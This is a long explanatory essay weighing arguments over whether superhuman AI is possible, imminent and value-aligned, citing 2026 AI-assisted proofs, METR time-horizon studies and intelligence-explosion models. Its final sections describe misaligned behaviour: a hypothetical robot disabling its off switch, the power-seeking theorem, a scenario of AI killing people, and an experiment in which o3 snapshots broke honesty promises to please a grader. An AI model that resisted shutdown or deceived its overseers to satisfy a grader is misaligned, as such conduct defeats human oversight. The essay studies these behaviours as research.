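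Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out tasks that programs can already learn. If we replace "human behaviour" with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the same steps prove that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. They would even prove that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Critics who use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against general intelligence make a similar mistake.

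Encrypting messages with a secret random key is a human behaviour that really is unlearnable, but it does not repair the proof. Other people cannot predict the encrypted messages either, so failing to predict them does not make a machine less capable than a person. Guerzhoy does not claim that human-like AI is feasible. Every learning method favours some patterns over others, and nobody may ever find one that favours the right patterns for learning human thought. We do know that such a learner can exist, because every child learns to behave like a person from a few years of experience, although evolution took a very long time to produce that ability.

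Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately" and are "decoys". Because their proof has a gap, these claims need separate evidence. Even if the gap were fixed, the theorem would be about imitating people, and a machine can surpass people without resembling them.

### Consciousness and understanding

Many people feel that a machine cannot be superior to us if nobody is at home inside it. The philosopher John Searle gave this feeling its best-known form in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book for answering written questions in Chinese. The answers are so good that readers outside take them for a native speaker's, although the person understands none of them. Applied to superintelligence, the argument runs:

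1. A computer only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. Manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding or consciousness.
3. A machine without understanding or consciousness cannot surpass people.
4. So no computer can surpass people.

Philosophers still dispute the second premise, but the argument fails even if we accept it. Searle's own example contradicts the third premise, because the room answers as well as a native speaker. If the room answered questions about virology better than any virologist, its answers would help someone make a vaccine or a weapon whether or not anything in the room understood them. The argument for risk concerns what a system does. Consciousness matters to other questions, such as whether an AI can suffer.

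Some critics use "understanding" to mean the ability to apply knowledge in unfamiliar cases. A machine without this ability would fall short of people, but the lack would show in its performance. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Five years later Aaronson titled a blog post "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis".

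### No ceiling at the human level

Refuting four arguments for a limit does not show that there is none. The positive case starts with the brain, a physical organ whose design reflects an animal's needs. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, because our ancestors had to carry it and feed it. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second, while light in an optical fibre travels about two million times faster. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Engineers can copy a trained program in minutes, whereas every human expert has to learn from the beginning.

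These figures don't show how to turn electricity into intelligence, and a badly designed program wastes whatever power it receives. But they make it unlikely that human ability is the highest possible, since nothing required evolution to continue to the physical maximum. Individual tasks can have ceilings. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could do better. The sceptic's case requires a similar ceiling in science, strategy and persuasion, but the wide differences between people in all three suggest that most of us are well below it.

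Go was once a favourite example of a game that needed human intuition, because it has far too many positions to search. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, so a critic could say that it had borrowed its skill from people. That objection did not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and the following year won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games for comparison was better at predicting experts' moves but worse at winning, which illustrates that a program can imitate people more closely without playing better.

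A system can surpass every person in ordinary conditions and still make errors that a person would notice. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into a kind of encirclement that the program misjudged, and a strong amateur learned to do the same without a computer's help.

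### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test than Go, because a mathematician working on an open problem does not know which ideas will matter or whether a solution exists. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an attempt by its model Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a long-standing bound on a related question. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

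The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separate checking programs had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, as experts had already written it in Lean's standard library.

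It is difficult to say how much of the proof is the machine's work, because Alpöge also contributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

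Two other results are less open to that doubt. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

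On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a generalisation of ordinary space, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three checkers. The audit also established that the proof covers Hilbert spaces, which matters because mathematicians had long known of counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces.

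### Where AI still falls short

*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, which Quanta Magazine published in November 2026, describes a less complete success. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. The last human advance in the record took 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*, while Claude beat the record in days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and the deeper question of whether ranks have any limit remains open. AI has been much faster than people at applying a known method here, but it has not yet supplied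 the new idea that the deeper question seems to need.

AI also often fails on open problems in general. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release and reported solutions or progress on fewer than 400. No human mathematician could match that, but a model that solved or made progress on only about one problem in ten is far from omniscient.

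Explaining a proof is another weak point. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and the work of explaining that has barely begun.

### Why checkable success is not success at everything

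A proof checker can test every attempted proof, just as the rules of Go determine the winner of every game. Developers can train a model on millions of these results, and the model can discard its failed attempts before anyone sees them. Outsiders can use the same checks to confirm a success within a day. The clearest evidence of superhuman ability therefore comes from the fields where machines have the best chance of achieving it. By contrast, someone who advises a government on a thirty-year pension reform gets one result, decades later, and can't tell how the alternatives would have turned out.

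The proofs refute the claim that machines can only rearrange what people have already written, and the claim that deep mathematics needs a faculty that computers lack. They do not refute every argument above. Landgrebe and Smith can accept the proofs, because mathematics, unlike conversation, has fixed rules. Van Rooij and colleagues can say that a program that proves theorems in 17 million lines is nothing like a human mind. Lucas and Penrose can point out that every Lean proof stays inside a formal system.

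However, the checking of the Riemann proof counts against the special insight that Penrose attributes to mathematicians. Two of the proof checkers have been proved never to accept a false theorem, but only "relative to set theory", which means that the proof assumes the standard axioms of mathematics. The mathematicians who certified the result relied on those axioms without an assumption-free proof that they are consistent, as any machine would have to.

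Whether machines will surpass people in all domains thus remains open, but checkable work includes dangerous abilities as well as harmless ones. An attempt to break into a computer either gains access or fails, usually within seconds, so a model can practise hacking much as it practises proofs. Persuasion is slower to measure, though an experimenter can count how many people change their minds. Planning a years-long campaign gives far less feedback, so sceptics who expect people to stay ahead have a better case there than in mathematics.

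## Whether superhuman AI will come soon or suddenly

Someone who accepts that machines could surpass people may still doubt that this will happen within decades. Sceptics make three claims about timing, often without distinguishing them: that superhuman AI is far off, that present methods cannot reach it, and that it will arrive gradually.

None of these implies the others. LeCun thinks large language models will not lead to human-level AI, but he runs a company that is trying to build an alternative, and a new method could work within a few years. Present methods might be sufficient but need thirty more years of ever larger data centres. AI could also reach the human level in 2080 and surpass it within a month, or reach it in 2030 and take decades to surpass it.

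Only the first claim contradicts the timing premise, and only if "far off" means more than a few decades. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work, is one of the better-informed forecasters who expect slower progress. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts are more cautious than those of the AI companies, but they still satisfy the timing premise.

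Gradual arrival is consistent with all four premises. But it would let people see weaker systems misbehave and give them time to respond, while a sudden arrival might leave them only one attempt to align superhuman AI.

### The ingredients that may be missing

Newport argues that scaling up language models "won't be nearly enough". In Newport's view, AI companies avoid saying what else they need by claiming that their models will work it out and program better versions of themselves. Newport calls this claim a recycled "trope" from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without looking at technical details.

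The age of an idea is weak evidence against it, since powered flight was already an old dream when it was achieved in 1903. It is fair to ask for technical detail, though, and until recently proponents had little to offer.

Since his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun has argued that machines still need a model of the physical world, learned largely from video and other sensory data, and the ability to plan by predicting what their actions will do. Gary Marcus also called for world models in a September 2025 *New York Times* essay. He wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and that start with some built-in knowledge of space, time and cause. Many researchers share the general doubt, including most respondents to a 2025 poll by the main American AI society.

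This objection is hard to test because "present methods" keep changing. Besides building models larger than GPT-3, developers in 2026 train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. They also give the models tools and let them work for hours. Some of these additions resemble what the critics asked for. A Lean proof checker, for example, uses explicit symbols and rules, so Marcus could fairly count the proofs of 2026 as a success for hybrids. But if companies can add missing ingredients as they go, the fact that new ones are needed does not tell us how long superhuman AI will take.

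### Good's argument and a simple model of it

The trope Newport has in mind comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

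The last step does not follow, because each generation might take longer than the one before to produce an improvement, or produce a smaller one. A simple model shows what the conclusion depends on.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, on a fixed stock of computer chips. Software efficiency means how much useful AI work those chips can do. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Then

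duration of the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × duration of the last one

The formula combines two effects. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research per month, which halves the time a given amount of research takes. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

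If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Factor per doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3 years 2 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 8.1 months | 87 months | about 27 years |

A modest difference in r separates an explosion from slow progress. With r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about four years and seven months. That is impossible, so r must fall as software approaches the best that the chips allow. The model therefore cannot predict how far an explosion would go. Progress can continue even with r = 0.7, since companies can also buy more chips.

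### Estimates of r and the shortage of experiments

Researchers estimate r by comparing past gains in software with the growth of research effort. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho obtained about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and values above and below 1 in other fields (*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, 2024). Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 for AI, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6 (*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, 2025). That range covers every row of the table, so we cannot yet tell from estimates of r which row applies.

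The main objection to the model is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. An idea for training a better AI system is of little use until somebody tests it, and testing takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million brilliant AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

To add this to the model, we can assume that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that doubling the labour alone multiplies the pace of research by only the square root of 2. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 that is about 1.26, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. It now accelerates only if r is above 2.

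Proponents reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If that requirement falls as fast as the computing power needed for AI labour, the original formula applies again. This is plausible for small experiments, but much less so for those that must be run at the full size of the latest model to show whether an idea still works at scale. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how readily labour can replace computing power. One version of their analysis implied that it can do so readily, but the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that it hardly can.

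Erdil's forecast is slower in large part because of this objection. Erdil has long argued that researchers found better algorithms largely because they had more computing power to search with, and extra computing power takes years to build.

### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

The software engineer François Chollet wrote the best-known attack on Good's argument, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). It can be set out as follows:

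1. Intelligence is always specialised for particular problems.
2. What a mind can achieve depends mostly on its surroundings. Most people with exceptional IQs achieve nothing exceptional.
3. No single mind has ever designed one more intelligent than itself. Civilisation makes inventions, through many people working over many generations.
4. Self-improving systems such as science already exist, and they progress at a steady rate because obstacles grow along with resources.
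5. So a self-improving AI will not explode either.

The first premise repeats the dispute over general intelligence. The second and third are true of an isolated mind, but an AI company runs many copies of a model trained on much of civilisation's written record. These copies can divide up the work and share what they find.

The fourth premise matters most. Chollet notes that the number of scientists has grown exponentially while the importance of their discoveries has stayed roughly level from decade to decade. But scientific discoveries do not directly produce more scientists, whereas more efficient AI software directly produces more AI research. The human economy had such a loop for most of history, because better techniques fed more people and more people had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that population growth sped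 up for most of the past million years as population rose. The loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. So a self-improving system can accelerate for a very long time, though this acceleration took millennia.

The philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024):

1. An intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs strong evidence.
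2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A process can go no faster than its slowest necessary part.
4. Physical limits will eventually stop any growth.
5. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in performance.

Thorstad then argues that the philosophers who defend the hypothesis, chiefly David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have not given the evidence needed to meet the first point. That complaint was reasonable when Thorstad made it.

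The second reason is true, but it does not settle whether r is above 1. Its standard example is the computer chip. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But over the following four decades, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, or roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. So r was far above 1 even though ideas became much harder to find.

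The fifth reason depends on the choice of units. Each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of points to a chess program's rating. The rating scale is built so that 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so gains that look linear in points are exponential in odds. Nobody knows which unit corresponds to the ability to do research.

Physical limits are real, but they may lie far above the human level. The third reason, which repeats the bottleneck objection, is the strongest of the five. Even if it is correct, it counts mainly against growth over many orders of magnitude. The risk argument requires much less growth, since a burst that ended somewhat above the best human organisations could still be dangerous.

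### METR's time horizons

Until 2025, both sides argued about timing with little direct measurement. Since then, the most cited evidence has come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how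 long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and harder tasks and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, and about tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, the longest horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in less than two years.

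Several weaknesses limit what we can conclude from that extrapolation:

- The human times are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. One bias remained untested, since METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people.
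- An hour is not a constant unit of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.
- The tasks are tidier than real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they need no knowledge of a particular company or project. METR itself compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, and found that models do substantially worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

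The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results bear on whether an intelligence explosion is likely, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research.

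Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, similarly found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks without such checks.

### AI research inside the companies

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment.

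On an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

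Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers. The most serious limitation is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR has seen some of the technical details Newport asked for, but outsiders still cannot check those that matter most to the dispute.

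Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, worked out what a doubling of overall progress would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, progress on algorithms must have risen two to three times.
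2. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour must have become the square of that, or four to nine times, more productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain in productivity of about twelve times. The agreement is suggestive, but self-reports of productivity are unreliable, and Cotra stresses that the right figure could be much higher or lower. On these assumptions, the bottleneck is so severe that making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the pace of progress. Cotra writes that if the gains nevertheless compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

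OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) put the work of the company's AI agents at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI also expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

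Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a 27-hour horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam compares what the two kinds of evidence imply about the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time (Naam, 2026). Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

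A constant gap of this size would only delay the trend by about 18 months at METR's latest rate, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, AI's progress on real research is slower than its progress on benchmarks, as well as behind it. Four months of data from one company cannot establish this, but they are the best current evidence that superhuman AI will arrive gradually.

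### Whether the curve will flatten

Sceptics often point out that exponential growth never lasts. Bacteria in a dish keep doubling until the food runs out, and airliners got faster every decade until the 1960s. Such growth follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off.

Alexander's reply is right on the narrow point that nothing shows where the levelling off will come, because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. If a quantity starts at 1 and initially doubles every period, then after five periods it reaches 32 on an exponential, 31.9 on an S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000, and 31.0 on one with a ceiling of 1,000. Nobody could tell these apart with measurements as rough as METR's. METR declines to fit an S-curve for this reason, and because it has seen no slowdown.

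The reply applies equally to proponents. If we can't tell from the data where the ceiling is, we can't tell from them that it lies above the human level. Proponents have to argue for a high ceiling on other grounds, such as the physical comparison between brains and computers.

Arguments about particular inputs are more informative than arguments from the general shape of growth curves. A company that spent $10 billion on computing power this year and tripled its spending annually would need more than the world's entire economic output within nine years. Growth in spending must therefore slow by the mid-2030s, and probably well before. Part of the recent acceleration may also come from a rapid shift of computing power into reinforcement learning, which can happen only once. Progress would then depend on better software, and therefore on r. A slowdown in the early 2030s is a reasonable forecast,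 but it would follow several more years of progress at roughly the present rate.

### Predictions that failed

Both sides have made predictions specific enough to fail. Among those who doubted what AI could do:

- In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. It took 19.
- In January 2022 LeCun said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year.
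- In 2022 a group of expert forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams notes that it happened in July 2025.
- In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, whose midterm exam ChatGPT had just taken and scored a D, bet that no AI would get As on five of six such exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A in March 2023.
- In February 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". METR's time horizons have done so since.

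Among proponents, and others who later joined them:

- In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.
- In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.
- In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Hospitals still needed them in 2021 and still do.
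- In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.
- In April 2025 the scenario *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85 per cent on a standard programming benchmark by the middle of that year. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, Aaron Staley pointed out that the best score in August was about 75 per cent.

Proponents have also been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, when one model had already reached about 12 hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours, though from a different set of tasks, suggests that the original guess was about right. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher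 Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that.

Some forecasts on each side did well. Marcus predicted in early 2024 that the year would bring either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Williams judges that a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has held up surprisingly well as an account of AI up to 2026.

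These are well-known examples, not a random sample, so counting them would prove little. The doubters were mostly wrong about particular tasks, which machines mastered years or decades earlier than predicted, while the proponents' largest errors were about when AI would surpass people overall. Rapid success on the next set of benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence that superintelligence is a year away. Better evidence would be AI systems that choose their own research directions well, or a rise in the in-house success rates at OpenAI and Google as steep as the one in METR's chart.

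## Whether a superhuman AI would share human values

Superhuman AI would be no threat if it wanted what people want. Sceptics give several reasons to expect that it will, or at least that it won't want anything dangerous. Some argue that intelligence brings no urge to dominate, others that a clever machine would understand what we meant, and others that a wise one would discover what is right. Many engineers expect to fix whatever goes wrong. The first argument conflicts with the third, because if intelligence brings no motives of its own, it won't make a machine want to do what is right.

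### Intelligence without ambition

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that people who fear AI project the psychology of an ambitious male onto a machine. Intelligence is the ability to find the means to a goal, and it does not determine what the goal is. Humans combine cleverness with a desire for status and power because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Pinker knows of no law that makes every intelligent system become a "ruthless conquistador". LeCun cites orangutans as clever animals that, being mostly solitary, have no wish to dominate others.

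Proponents can accept all of this, because their argument doesn't depend on ambition. In *AI 2027*, the scenario Pinker quotes at the start of his November essay, an AI kills people because they are "too much of an impediment" to its building projects. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some aims serve almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They expect these aims to include staying in operation, acquiring resources, keeping the final goal unchanged and improving one's own abilities.

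Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the point with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone, but 1 if it can disable the switch without hindering the delivery. A program that maximises the score will therefore disable the switch, although nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

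LeCun replied to Russell in 2019 that designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to leave out safeguards. They could, for example, subtract 0.05 from the robot's score for touching the switch. If completing its task scores 1, disabling the switch first would yield 0.95, so the robot would leave it alone as long as the chance of being switched off stayed below 5 per cent. But the penalty covers only the act that the designers thought of. Even if they make it larger, they cannot list every other way the robot could avoid being switched off, and a cleverer machine will find more of them. Russell's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to stop it as evidence that it is doing something wrong.

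The example also shows why instrumental convergence may be weak in practice, since the robot gained only 0.01 by disabling the switch. A system with a short, easy task has little use for power, and one that doesn't maximise anything may ignore such a small gain. But the danger grows as tasks become longer and more ambitious, because resources and uninterrupted operation become more valuable. Companies are training AI for such tasks.

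### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed this reasoning mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a standard model of decision-making, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each state carries a reward. They defined the power of a state, roughly, as the reward a perfect agent could collect starting from that state, averaged over many possible ways of assigning the rewards.

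In a simple case, a robot stands between two doors. One leads to being switched off for good. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them for ever. A far-sighted robot cares only about where it ends up. If we assign rewards to the four final states at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the robot should choose the corridor under three quarters of the possible reward schemes. With *n* rooms, the share is

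n / (n + 1)

which comes to 99 per cent for 99 rooms. The theorem extends this counting argument to any environment where the options behind one choice include a copy of the options behind another. For most reward schemes, the agent does at least as well by choosing the larger set.

The theorem's "most" refers to all the ways of shuffling rewards among states, whereas developers select for behaviour that people find useful. The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and acts perfectly. Turner has since warned against using it as evidence about trained systems, because reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that maximises reward.

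The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow granted the assumption of random goals in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) and still found support for only some of Bostrom's predictions. Rational agents lean towards keeping their desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but Gallow found no general bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list. Thorstad makes the related point that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity, since the robot in the corridor does so without harming anyone.

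LeCun is therefore wrong that a motive to seize resources must be hardwired, but the mathematics does not show that such a motive is likely or strong. How likely and how strong it is depends on which goals training produces.

### Understanding what people meant

In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligence told to make paperclips turns the world, including its people, into paperclips. Pinker considers the scenario self-refuting. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means in context, so a machine clever enough to convert the planet would know that nobody had asked it to.

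Language models have largely confirmed Pinker's view of understanding. A chatbot asked for the fastest way to empty a burning building does not recommend explosives. Older writing on AI risk often describes machines that obey instructions too literally. Proponents who expected this difficulty should worry less about it now, because developers can describe what they want in ordinary English and expect a model to understand.

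A system can know what people want without being motivated to provide it. A confidence trickster understands the victim's wishes well. Biologists know that natural selection shaped sexual desire because it leads to children, but they still use contraception.

The best experimental evidence for this gap comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers intend or to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two motives produce the same behaviour. The researchers, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, had to separate them:

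1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, about a world in which OpenAI's leadership values honesty but the grader rewards finishing the task.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, so that it would act as if they were true. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks in which a model must either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the job.

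The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the instructions instead, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

The experiment used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about twice as high with the first grader as with the second early in training, and about 68 times as high later on.

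Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users and leadership, while their choices in conflicts between other parties changed much less. To check the method, the team also trained models to please a known party, and the method correctly identified that party.

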